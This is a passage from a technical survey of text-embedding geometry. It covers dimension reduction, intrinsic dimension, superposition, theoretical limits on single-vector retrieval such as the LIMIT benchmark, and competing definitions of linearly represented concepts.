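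Their explanation is that many coordinates reduce performance. When they removed one coordinate at a time from E5-large's embeddings, the average classification score rose for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates. The changes were tiny, at most a few ten-thousandths on a score of 0.714. Removing a coordinate with no real effect could also raise or lower the score slightly by chance, so this count is weak evidence that the coordinates are harmful in general.

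### Matryoshka training and current models

Some developers train their models so that users can shorten the vectors by keeping only the first coordinates. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced this method. In each training step, the developers calculate the loss separately on, for instance, the first 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768 coordinates, and minimise a weighted sum of the results. This trains the early coordinates to be useful without the later ones. Qwen3-Embedding, Google's EmbeddingGemma and version 5 of Jina's embedding models all use the method.

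Matryoshka training helps less than its popularity suggests. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five language models as text embedders, each with and without the Matryoshka loss. The ordinary versions did as well or better until about 80% of the coordinates were removed, after which the Matryoshka versions did better. The Matryoshka versions also had much larger variance in their early coordinates, so the order of their coordinates carries information, whereas in most models it is arbitrary. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found a sign of this in Nomic, Qwen3 and a Jina model, where nearest neighbours shared a fine-grained category more often when they were computed from the first coordinates than from the last ones or a shuffled set.

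Other measurements from 2026 also support a difference between tasks. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five models kept 94–98% of their patent-search score with 512 coordinates and at least 88% with 256. With 64 coordinates, the weakest kept 62.5%. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows a similar drop in artificial data when vectors have too few coordinates for the structure they must represent.

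Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also stored each remaining coordinate with fewer bits, using the same classification datasets as the earlier study. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding takes 114,688 bits, but 11 bits or fewer were enough for 99.5% of its classification score. Eleven bits can distinguish at most 2,048 texts, so the classification tasks need very little of what an embedding contains. With the same number of bits, search fell to 5.9% of its original score, and it took about 1,150 bits to reach 96.0%. The newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave similar results on classification, where its score fell from 89.51 to 88.62 with 128 bits per text.

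Reducing the number of coordinates can also substantially rearrange the embeddings with little change in average scores. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) recorded the ten nearest neighbours of each of 872 sentences before and after PCA. For MiniLM, a small model, reducing the vectors from 384 to 64 coordinates replaced about half of the neighbours, but a sentiment classifier's predictions rarely changed.

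Sentences whose neighbourhoods had a high intrinsic dimension lost more neighbours after PCA, but this link almost vanished once Loganathan and colleagues controlled for other properties, including how much of each centred vector lay within the retained subspace. Texts that differ from the average in unusual directions lose the most neighbours, because PCA discards directions in which the collection as a whole varies little.

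### The shared mean and the dominant directions

Researchers studying earlier kinds of vector found two features that can make a cloud of vectors look narrower than it is. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) found that word vectors have a large shared mean and that a few directions dominate the variance around it. After they subtracted the mean and removed roughly one principal component for every 100 coordinates, the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better. Ethayarajh (2019) found that the hidden states of unrelated words in models such as BERT and GPT-2 often have high cosine similarity, as if all the vectors lay in a narrow cone.

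Bounias and Ploux (2026), in *Geometry of Semantic Space*, averaged 768-dimensional hidden states from CamemBERT, a French language model, to represent groups of related words. The cosines between these averages centred on about 0.9. The simpler explanation is that the vectors share a large mean. For vectors scaled to length 1, an average cosine of 0.9 implies a mean vector of length about 0.95. Bounias and Ploux instead attribute the high cosines to the difficulty of using so many dimensions, but unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.04 of 0, so high dimensionality alone would not produce cosines near 0.9.

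A narrow cone is not evidence of low dimension, because centring the embeddings removes the cone without changing their intrinsic or effective dimension.

Dominant directions remain after centring and can greatly reduce the effective dimension. The earlier cloud had a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in each of 1,000 others. Removing the dominant direction raises its effective dimension from about 4 to 1,000.

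Whether to remove such directions depends on what information they encode. Loganathan and colleagues cite evidence that the top components of word vectors track how common a word is, which usually interferes with comparing meanings. But in gte-Qwen2, the top two components are nearly sufficient for classification, so removing them would probably discard much of the information about the label. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also cite studies in which greater isotropy did not improve clustering.

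A 2025 study by Takeshita and colleagues found between 1 and 32 coordinates per model with extreme values in the average embedding. In five of the six models, removing these outliers affected search no more than removing the same number of other coordinates. The exception was E5-mistral, which scored 0.651 without its 32 outliers and 0.626 without 32 other coordinates. Because the outliers are large entries in the average embedding, removing them is a crude form of centring, which may explain the higher score.

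### Dimension within a single text

Other studies report intrinsic dimensions of around 10, but they measure variation among the tokens within a single text, not variation between texts. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) examined 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens. For each text, it estimated the intrinsic dimension of the set of last-layer hidden states of all the tokens. The average was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic writing, and 10.5 for creative writing and opinion.

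Repetition explains part of the pattern. Texts had higher dimensions when their vocabulary was more varied and lower ones when they repeated words from sentence to sentence. The estimates changed little when Pedashenko and colleagues altered texts in ways that destroyed the meaning but kept the pattern of repetition. Scientific writing reuses the same terms, so its low figure need not mean that its ideas are simple. The team also excluded any text with an estimate below 2 or above 18, which narrowed the range somewhat.

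Pedashenko and colleagues suggest that each text's cloud of embeddings has an intrinsic dimension of about 10 but about 60 dimensions by linear measures, and so must be strongly curved. They inferred the figure of 60 indirectly, from the finding that the share of variance in a text's top k components correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension when k was about 60. This peak shows where texts differ most consistently rather than how many directions any one text uses.

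*Less is More* pools hidden states from thousands of texts and tracks their local intrinsic dimension during training. In one experiment, the researchers trained the language model RoBERTa further on dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations for new dialogues from the same collection and hardly changed for Reddit comments or Wikipedia.

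In another experiment, they trained a tiny model to add numbers modulo 197. The model soon memorised its training examples, but in some runs it learned to solve new ones only much later. The local dimension of the training data dropped at about the time the model began to solve new examples, and it did not drop in the same way in runs where the model never generalised. Both results suggest that specialising in a task can reduce the dimension of the task's data, much as a clustering prompt does for a text embedding. However, both come from hidden states rather than text embeddings, and the second comes from a model whose hidden states have only 128 coordinates.

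### Evidence against a smooth surface

Estimating intrinsic dimension requires assuming that the points lie near a surface with a definite dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on the token embeddings of the language models GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as rᵈ, so a log-log plot of this number against r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes abruptly at some distance, the neighbourhood does not look like a smooth surface.

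They also tested the looser assumption that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. One example is a thick sheet, which looks three-dimensional from close up and two-dimensional from further away. In this kind of structure the slope can fall as r grows but shouldn't rise, so a significant rise rules it out too.

| Model | Tokens | Reject smooth surface | Reject fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
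|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 small, 7 larger | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma | 32,016 | 33 | 0 small, 1 larger | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral | 32,016 | 40 | 1 small, 2 larger | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia | 50,254 | 54 | 0 small, 0 larger | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a single real violation is enough to show that the whole set does not lie on a smooth surface. The results are highly significant even after correction for testing so many tokens. The tokens that pass don't confirm that they lie on a smooth surface, because a token can pass for lack of evidence. Many of the failures are word beginnings or fragments, and some have several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb.

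Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if that surface can bend sharply enough, so the conclusion also depends on how much curvature Robinson and colleagues allowed. They chose the limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Their result shows only that the token embeddings either do not lie on a smooth surface or lie on a very sharply curved one.

A single number for a model's dimension can mislead, because the dimension depends on the radius at which it is measured and varies between tokens. In GPT-2, the median dimension is 389 at a small radius and 14 at a larger one. In Mistral, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter have 220 or more.

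These results do not transfer directly to text embeddings. A vocabulary is a fixed list of words and word fragments, but small edits can change a text gradually, which might fill in gaps between points. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, irregularities among token embeddings persist in a language model's output, but did not test the vectors that embedding models produce for whole texts. Their method works on any set of points, so one could run it on text embeddings.

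### What "low-dimensional" can mean here

The evidence supports two fairly modest versions of the claim that text embeddings are low-dimensional. Near any one text, embeddings seem to vary along a few tens of dimensions, although this figure depends on the scale of measurement. Across a whole collection, most of the variance lies in between 20 and a few hundred directions, and changing the prompt can move a model from one end of that range to the other.

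Cutting embeddings to about their intrinsic or effective dimension lowers search scores. The intrinsic dimension of gte-Qwen2 is 38 under similarity prompts and about the same for search passages, but 32 coordinates retain only 60% of the search score. Even 256 principal components, close to the effective dimension under search prompts, score 66.30, against 69.22 for the full vector. Directions with little variance therefore still help to tell documents apart. The variance is concentrated, but the embeddings aren't confined to a flat subspace of a few dozen or even a few hundred dimensions.

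The measurements also do not show whether individual concepts have their own directions. They do show that an instruction can make one property, such as sentiment, dominate an embedding. Without that instruction, an embedding may still contain the property in a direction with too little variance for any of these measures to detect.

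## How much a vector of limited dimension can distinguish

Search systems distinguish billions of texts using vectors of about 1,000 coordinates, and most of the variance in those vectors lies along far fewer directions. Each text can easily have its own vector, since 1,024 coordinates would allow about 10³⁰⁸ different vectors even if each coordinate could take only two values. Limits appear only when a simple operation, such as a dot product, has to extract information from the vector. Researchers have studied two versions of this problem, in which the operation must either identify which of many concepts are present in a single vector or use a query's vector to find the right set of documents.

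### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. It can hold far more if the cosine between each pair is allowed to be anywhere from −ε to ε, for some small ε.

The proof uses n random vectors with d coordinates, each coordinate set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss. Every vector then has length 1, and the cosine of any two is an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d in size. The chance that this size exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if n is at most e^(dε²/4), the chance that at least one pair exceeds ε is below 1. Some set of n vectors therefore has every pairwise cosine between −ε and ε.

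With 4,096 coordinates, this argument guarantees about 28,000 vectors whose pairwise cosines are within 0.1 of 0, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2. With 1,024 coordinates and a limit of 0.1, it guarantees only 13, which is useless because that space contains 1,024 exactly perpendicular vectors. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with the dimension d, but it exceeds d only when dε² is large, where ε is the limit on the cosines.

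The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) extends the idea from perpendicular vectors to any set of points. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a version with explicit constants. For any n vectors of any dimension, some linear map into (32 ln n)/ε² dimensions preserves every squared length to within a fraction ε. Applying the lemma to the differences between text vectors preserves the distances between texts. A million texts have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so keeping all squared distances within 20% takes about 21,600 dimensions by this formula. A billion texts take about 32,600. The constant is larger than necessary, but because the formula is logarithmic, a thousand times as many texts need only about one and a half times as many dimensions.

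### Superposition

Superposition means storing more concept directions than there are dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models do this. Suppose that a text's vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present in it, and we test for a concept by taking the dot product with its direction. The result is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, plus the cosines between its direction and those of the other concepts present. Each cosine is small, but their sum can be large enough to hide whether the concept is present.

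For example, if a million concepts have random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/32 in size. When a text contains 10 concepts, their overlaps with an absent concept typically add up to about 0.10. If we count a concept as present when its dot product with the text's vector exceeds 0.5, the expected number of false detections is about 0.2 per text. With 20 concepts present, the typical error is only 0.14, but the expected number of false detections rises to about 170. With 1,000 present, the typical error is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore requires that few of the stored concepts be present at once. Adding directions also loses the information about which attribute belongs to which object.

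Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how the required dimension grows with the number of concepts. They assume that a hidden state is a weighted sum of one vector per concept, that at most k of n concepts are active at once, and that every concept's value must be recoverable to within a fixed error for any combination of active concepts. If any algorithm can be used to recover the values, older results on compressed sensing show that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is enough. If each concept's value must be recovered with one fixed set of weights, as in a linear probe, a dimension of order k² log n is enough, and at least about k² log(n/k)/log k is necessary. For 10 active concepts out of a million, k log(n/k) is 115 and k² log n is 1,382, ignoring constant factors.

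The sufficient dimension comes from the random vectors above, with overlaps limited to ε = (allowed error)/k so that the total stays within the allowed error even if k overlaps all add in the same direction. For an error of 0.5, this takes about 22,100 dimensions. The earlier example needed only 1,024 because it allowed occasional false detections, whereas Garg and colleagues allow none for any combination of active concepts. Doubling the number of active concepts from 10 to 20 quadruples the required dimension, but increasing the number of stored concepts from a million to a trillion only doubles it.

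The lower bound relies on the fact that a large table of dot products with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere must have high rank. If the dimension is too low, every sufficiently large group of concepts contains a pair that interfere with each other. Some concept must then receive interference from so many others, all shifting its value in the same direction, that the total exceeds the allowed error. Garg and colleagues show that adding a cut-off or a non-linear function after the dot product doesn't help much.

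The concepts' own directions need not be nearly perpendicular. Recovering one concept accurately depends on the angle between its readout vector (the weights that recover its value) and the displacement vectors of the other concepts (the shifts those concepts cause). In the toy example, the sentiment and topic vectors have a cosine of 0.6, but the weights (1, −0.75, 0) recover sentiment exactly because their dot product with the topic vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0. A third concept in the same plane would generally make exact recovery impossible. When all displacement and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the allowed error is small, each concept's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

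The evidence that trained models use superposition comes mainly from language models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of interpretable directions from the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the hidden states have coordinates. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The number of directions it finds is not an independent count of concepts, because the method is built on the assumption that hidden states have this structure, and researchers choose the length of the list.

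*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measures the cosines between pairs of token embeddings in dozens of language models. For each model, it takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the upper limit on overlap between unrelated directions. This limit is below 0.1 in one group of models and above 0.2 in the other, and Guha concludes that the second group does not use superposition in its token embeddings. That conclusion is doubtful because the average cosine in the second group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which a large mean vector shared by the embeddings could explain. Guha also reports that the number of nearly perpendicular trained vectors that fit in a space is far higher than the Johnson-Lindenstrauss formula predicts.

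### Retrieving sets of documents

In embedding-based search, a document's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's, and relevant documents must score higher than all the others. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) represents the task as a relevance matrix, with a row for each query, a column for each document, and a 1 wherever the document is relevant. If query and document vectors have dimension d, the matrix of their scores has rank at most d. The smallest dimension that works for a task is therefore the lowest rank of any score matrix in which every query's relevant documents score higher than the others.

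Weller and colleagues show that the dimension needed is either the sign rank of the relevance matrix or one less. Sign rank is an older concept from the study of communication between computers. Here, it is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries are positive where the relevance matrix has a 1 and negative where it has a 0.

Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved in 1985 that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 if no query has more than k relevant documents, however many documents there are. Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a collection of any size. To see why, number the documents and give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The dot product of this vector with a query vector is a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the query's coordinates. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, choose the polynomial −(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 6.5)(t − 7.5), which is positive at 3 and 7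 and negative at every other whole number. All the document vectors lie on a single curve, so a set of vectors with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can still make every pair retrievable.

Real systems, however, round their numbers and embed texts imperfectly, so relevant documents must score clearly higher than irrelevant ones. For vectors of length 1, a margin of m means that every relevant document scores at least 2m above every irrelevant one. For a similar construction with 50,000 documents, Bangachev and colleagues derive a guaranteed margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers.

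Weller and colleagues prove that if every set of k documents out of n must be retrievable with margin m, then

d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/m),

where "n choose k" is the number of such sets. Take two different sets, and a document from each that is not in the other. The first set's query must score its own document higher by 2m, and the second set's query must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + m)/m)ᵈ of them, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

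Suppose there are a million documents, 10 relevant documents per query, and a margin of 0.1. There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible sets of 10 documents, and the natural logarithm of this number is 123. Dividing by log 11, which is 2.40, gives 51.3, so at least 52 dimensions are necessary. For a billion documents, at least 81 dimensions are necessary. Weller and colleagues also calculate that sets of 100 from a million documents need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296, close to the 4,096 coordinates of the largest common embeddings.

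### How many dimensions are enough

The bound gives a minimum but doesn't show that any dimension is sufficient. Bangachev and colleagues settle this up to a constant factor. They start from the best margin that unlimited dimensions would allow. If every document has its own axis and each query vector points equally towards its k relevant documents, each relevant document scores 1/√k and all others score 0, so the margin is 1/(2√k). They prove that no embedding with a common cut-off for all queries can have an appreciably larger margin if every set of k documents must be retrievable and k is much smaller than n.

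This ceiling is 0.16 for sets of 10 and 0.05 for sets of 100. Weller and colleagues allow each query its own cut-off, but a short averaging argument shows that the margin still can't exceed 1/√(2k − 1), or about 0.07 for sets of 100. The figures of 425 and 3,296 are therefore based on a margin of 0.1 that no embedding can reach for sets of 100 or 1,000, whatever its dimension. With a margin of 0.05, the figure for sets of 100 falls from 425 to about 335.

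The axis construction uses as many dimensions as there are documents. The main result of Bangachev and colleagues is that a far smaller dimension, of order k log(n/k), is necessary and sufficient for a margin of order 1/√k. For sets of 10, k log(n/k) rises only from 115 to 184 as the collection grows from a million documents to a billion. The result gives a rate of growth rather than an exact dimension, so it can't be used to show that 1,024 coordinates are enough for a particular collection. It does explain how vectors of a fixed, modest length can keep working as collections grow.

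Bangachev and colleagues use the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to compress only the document vectors, then show that suitable query vectors must still exist. Compressing the query vectors too, while preserving every dot product, would take a dimension of order k² log n because there are so many possible queries. For a given query, they reverse the vectors of all irrelevant documents. A query vector with margin m and a cut-off of 0 exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has a length of at least m. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but each lies close to a simple average of about 1/m² of the vectors, with repeats allowed, so the lemma has to preserve only the lengths of these simple averages. The dimension this takes is of the same order as the logarithm of their number, which is (log n)/m², or k log n since m is about 1/(2√k).

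The rates k² log n and k log(n/k) also appear in the work on superposition, for a related reason. Fixed document vectors play the same role as fixed readout vectors, because each must give a high dot product with the query vector when its document belongs to the set and a low one otherwise. If the query vector had to be a sum of one vector per document in the set, the k² log n rate would apply, but a query vector that can depend on the set in any way needs only the lower rate. An embedding model is a non-linear function of its text, so the higher rate applies only if the model represents concepts by adding up fixed directions.

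Real use also requires much less than the ability to retrieve every possible set of documents. Weller and colleagues calculate that QUEST, a benchmark with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, has about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of relevant documents. Its 3,357 queries test a negligible share of them.

### The training loss changes the apparent limit

To find the limit in practice, Weller and colleagues optimized document and query vectors directly, without texts or a language model, to retrieve every pair of documents. They used InfoNCE, a version of the contrastive loss given earlier. They succeeded for up to 120 documents with 20 dimensions and up to 626 with 45. By extrapolation, they estimated limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, and concluded that even the largest embeddings could not represent all pairs in a web-scale collection.

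Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query-document pair separately instead of comparing documents with each other. For collections of 20 to 240 documents, the number of dimensions needed stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five. By the earlier figures, InfoNCE needs about 29 dimensions for 240 documents. The sigmoid loss also produced consistently larger margins at the same dimension. The extrapolated limits therefore depend on the training method at least as much as on the geometry.

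A likely reason is that InfoNCE makes relevant documents compete with each other. If a query's two relevant documents score 0.8 and 0.7 and the temperature is 0.02, the second document contributes a loss of about 5, even if every irrelevant document scores far lower. The sigmoid loss has no such term, and driving it towards zero separates relevant from irrelevant documents. This explanation may not apply to the original experiment, because the formula Weller and colleagues print combines the relevant documents before taking the logarithm. That version of the loss can be near zero even when only one of the two relevant documents ranks highly.

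It is unclear whether the sigmoid loss would improve real text embeddings. Weller and colleagues report that developers of text-only models almost never use it because it performs worse, although it is common in models that embed images and text together.

### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a benchmark that tests the same idea with real text-embedding models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that a named person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46 people, chosen because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough for the queries to cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents. The scores are the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the top results:

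| Model | Full version, top 100 | Small version, top 2 | Small version, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| E5-Mistral | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

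Choosing 20 of the 46 documents at random would score 43. The first six models produce one vector per text, GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for each token, and BM25 matches keywords. BM25 has an advantage because queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

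Lack of dimensions can't be the main problem, although Weller and colleagues take these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on single vectors. Scores do fall when they keep fewer coordinates. Promptriever's top-2 score on the small version drops from 54.3 with 4,096 coordinates to 6.1 with 32. But in their other experiments, free vectors with 12 coordinates can retrieve every pair among the 46 documents. When they trained a real model with 32 coordinates directly on the test queries, it placed 98.4% of the relevant documents in the top 10. Training on similar queries about other items raised the top-10 score to at most 2.8%, even with 1,024 coordinates.

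A rough calculation based on superposition also suggests that vectors of the usual length have more than enough dimensions for LIMIT. Suppose that each item had a random direction, each document's vector were the sum of its 50 items' directions, and each query's vector were its item's direction. By this estimate, about 95% of the relevant documents would appear in the top 100 results on the full version with 1,024 coordinates, and nearly all would appear in the top two with 4,096. This crude scheme couldn't handle synonyms.

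### Good query vectors that training does not find

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the best retrieval that document vectors allow with what trained query encoders achieve. For each query, they kept the document vectors fixed and searched for a query vector that ranked all the relevant documents above the rest. This search uses the correct answers, so it shows what is possible but is not a usable retrieval method. Across 20 datasets, the vectors found this way nearly always retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with the 768-coordinate vectors of DistilBERT, a small language model. The main exception was a dataset with a median of 529 relevant documents per query. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% of the relevant documents and often retrieved less than 25%.

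Any correct ranking counts towards these ceilings, however small the margin, so they may overstate what a robust system could achieve. Comparing training and test queries is more informative. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved all the relevant documents for its training queries but only 6.8% for new ones, although it had seen all 46 relevant documents during training. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, its score fell from 98.2% on training queries to 24.5% on new ones. A different fine-tuning method might do better, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain a failure that appears only on new queries.

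Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and still be hard to learn. In their artificial task, each bit of a document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list, so changing one word can change the answer completely. A small neural network can compute the right query vectors. But a learner that uses only averages over the training data, as gradient-based training does under certain conditions, needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. A learner that solves equations from individual examples finds the hidden lists quickly. The proof shows that a gap can arise between what an encoder can compute and what it learns, but it doesn't explain the gap on LIMIT, because few real searches resemble this task.

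Keeping several vectors per text seems to make learning easier. After fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT retrieved 99.8% of the relevant documents for new LIMIT queries. But such models also store many more numbers per text, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that earlier work had not ruled out that a single vector of the same total size could do as well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) rule out this possibility for one family of tasks, in which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank documents correctly but multiple vectors need not be. Since 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, some queries in these tasks must have exponentially many. The tasks show a real limit of dimension, but they are very different from LIMIT, where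 each query has only two relevant documents.

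## What it means to say a concept is linearly represented

Calculations about superposition assume that each concept has its own direction, but researchers mean several different things by this. Victor Veitch, who co-wrote a widely cited formal version of the linear representation hypothesis in 2024, said in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he gave up on determining whether the hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it meant. He counted at least three distinct ideas in the literature. The confusion is partly about what a concept is and partly about what its direction is supposed to do.

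### Four ways to define a concept

Many studies define a concept by labels. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses 2,000 Yelp reviews, half labelled positive and half negative. The choice of labels can decide the result. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of coordinates fitted to labelled examples, distinguished black discs from white ones in its hidden states with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but the conversion reverses at every turn. In the toy example, swapping the labels on the restaurant texts similarly left no single direction for praise.

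A second definition uses counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". In principle, this removes the influence of anything correlated with the label. But as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) acknowledges, such pairs are hard to construct, and other factors may change along with the intended one. Some concepts also have no natural opposite. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, for which Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

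Concepts that come in degrees need a rating scale. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) had oncologists grade the medical urgency of patients' search queries from 0 ("I have a cough") to 2 ("My face is swollen can't breathe"). These grades are ordered, but the step from 0 to 1 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. The raters' consistency also roughly limits how well any direction in the embedding space can predict the grades.

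Finally, a concept can be a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns from hidden states, which researchers name afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. Each feature has its own direction by construction, and researchers choose the number of features. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with enough features could learn one for each of the nine coloured shapes instead of one for each of the six underlying properties.

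### Four claims under one name

Whichever definition they use, researchers make at least four different claims about the vectors.

| Claim | Meaning | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant displacement | Changing the concept adds the same vector whatever else the text is about | Going from complaint to praise always adds (2, 0, 0) |
| Linear readout | A weighted sum of coordinates, plus a constant, gives the concept's value | First coordinate minus 0.75 times the second equals s |
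| Sum of components | The vector is a sum of one vector per concept | s(1, 0, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) |
| Shared subspace | One flat subspace carries all the information about the concept | Outside the line through (1, 0, 0), the embedding depends only on topic |

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes a strict form of the displacement claim, in which changing a concept always adds the same vector, from a looser form, in which it adds some multiple of that vector. The looser definition is too broad because it allows negative multiples. Sentiment would still count as linear if the positive and negative labels were swapped for restaurants but not for films, even though the displacements for the two would then point in opposite directions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes the same problem with shapes, where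 changing a circle to a square in red objects produces the same displacement as changing a square to a circle in blue ones. Its definition excludes such cases by requiring all the displacements to lie in a common cone, so no two can point in opposite directions.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a sum of components, which is also the assumption behind the superposition calculations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the influential 2022 definition, which he helped to write, conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they add up and scale like vectors. He considers the second idea more important, because most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions but not to features that don't add.

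"Subspace" is also used for two different claims. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses it for the claim in the table, that a linear subspace encodes all the information about a concept. In the 2024 formalisation by Park, Choe and Veitch, the claim is only that the displacements of all counterfactual pairs share a subspace, so other directions may also carry information about the concept.

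These claims are not all equivalent. If every combination of concept values is possible, the embeddings are sums of components exactly when every concept has a constant displacement. But neither property guarantees a readout. Suppose topic had the same vector as sentiment, (1, 0, 0). Both concepts would still have constant displacements, but film complaints and restaurant praise would have identical embeddings, so no readout could recover the sentiment.

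A single coordinate can also identify sentiment when no single displacement turns complaints into praise for every topic. Suppose that all complaints have −1 as their first coordinate, and that going from complaint to praise adds (2, 3, 0) for films and (2, −3, 0) for restaurants. The first coordinate is then −1 for all complaints and 1 for all praise, although the displacement differs between the two topics.

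### Displacement and readout point in different directions

In the original toy example, both claims hold for sentiment, but with different vectors. Raising s by one unit adds the displacement vector (1, 0, 0). The readout vector, which cancels the topic, is (1, −0.75, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

Using one vector in place of the other causes errors. The dot product with the displacement vector depends on topic as well as sentiment, as the projections onto the sentiment line did earlier. Adding the readout vector to an embedding changes its topic. For example, film complaint is (−0.4, 0.8, 0) after centring. Adding 1.28 times the readout vector raises its sentiment from −1 to +1 and gives (0.88, −0.16, 0), but its topic value falls from +1 to −0.2, slightly on the restaurant side. Adding (2, 0, 0) instead would have raised the sentiment by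 the same amount without changing the topic.

Multiplying the readout vector by the covariance matrix gives (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48, 0), which is the displacement vector (1, 0, 0). Sadeghi and Becker state the general rule for a readout that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each. Multiplying this readout by the covariance matrix gives a multiple of the difference between the class means, which is the usual estimate of the displacement. The readout and the mean difference generally point in different directions when the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others.

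Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters for hidden states in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from a readout adjusted for the spread within each class to the plain mean difference. They scored each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, which is added to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour. To compare steering effects fairly, they scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

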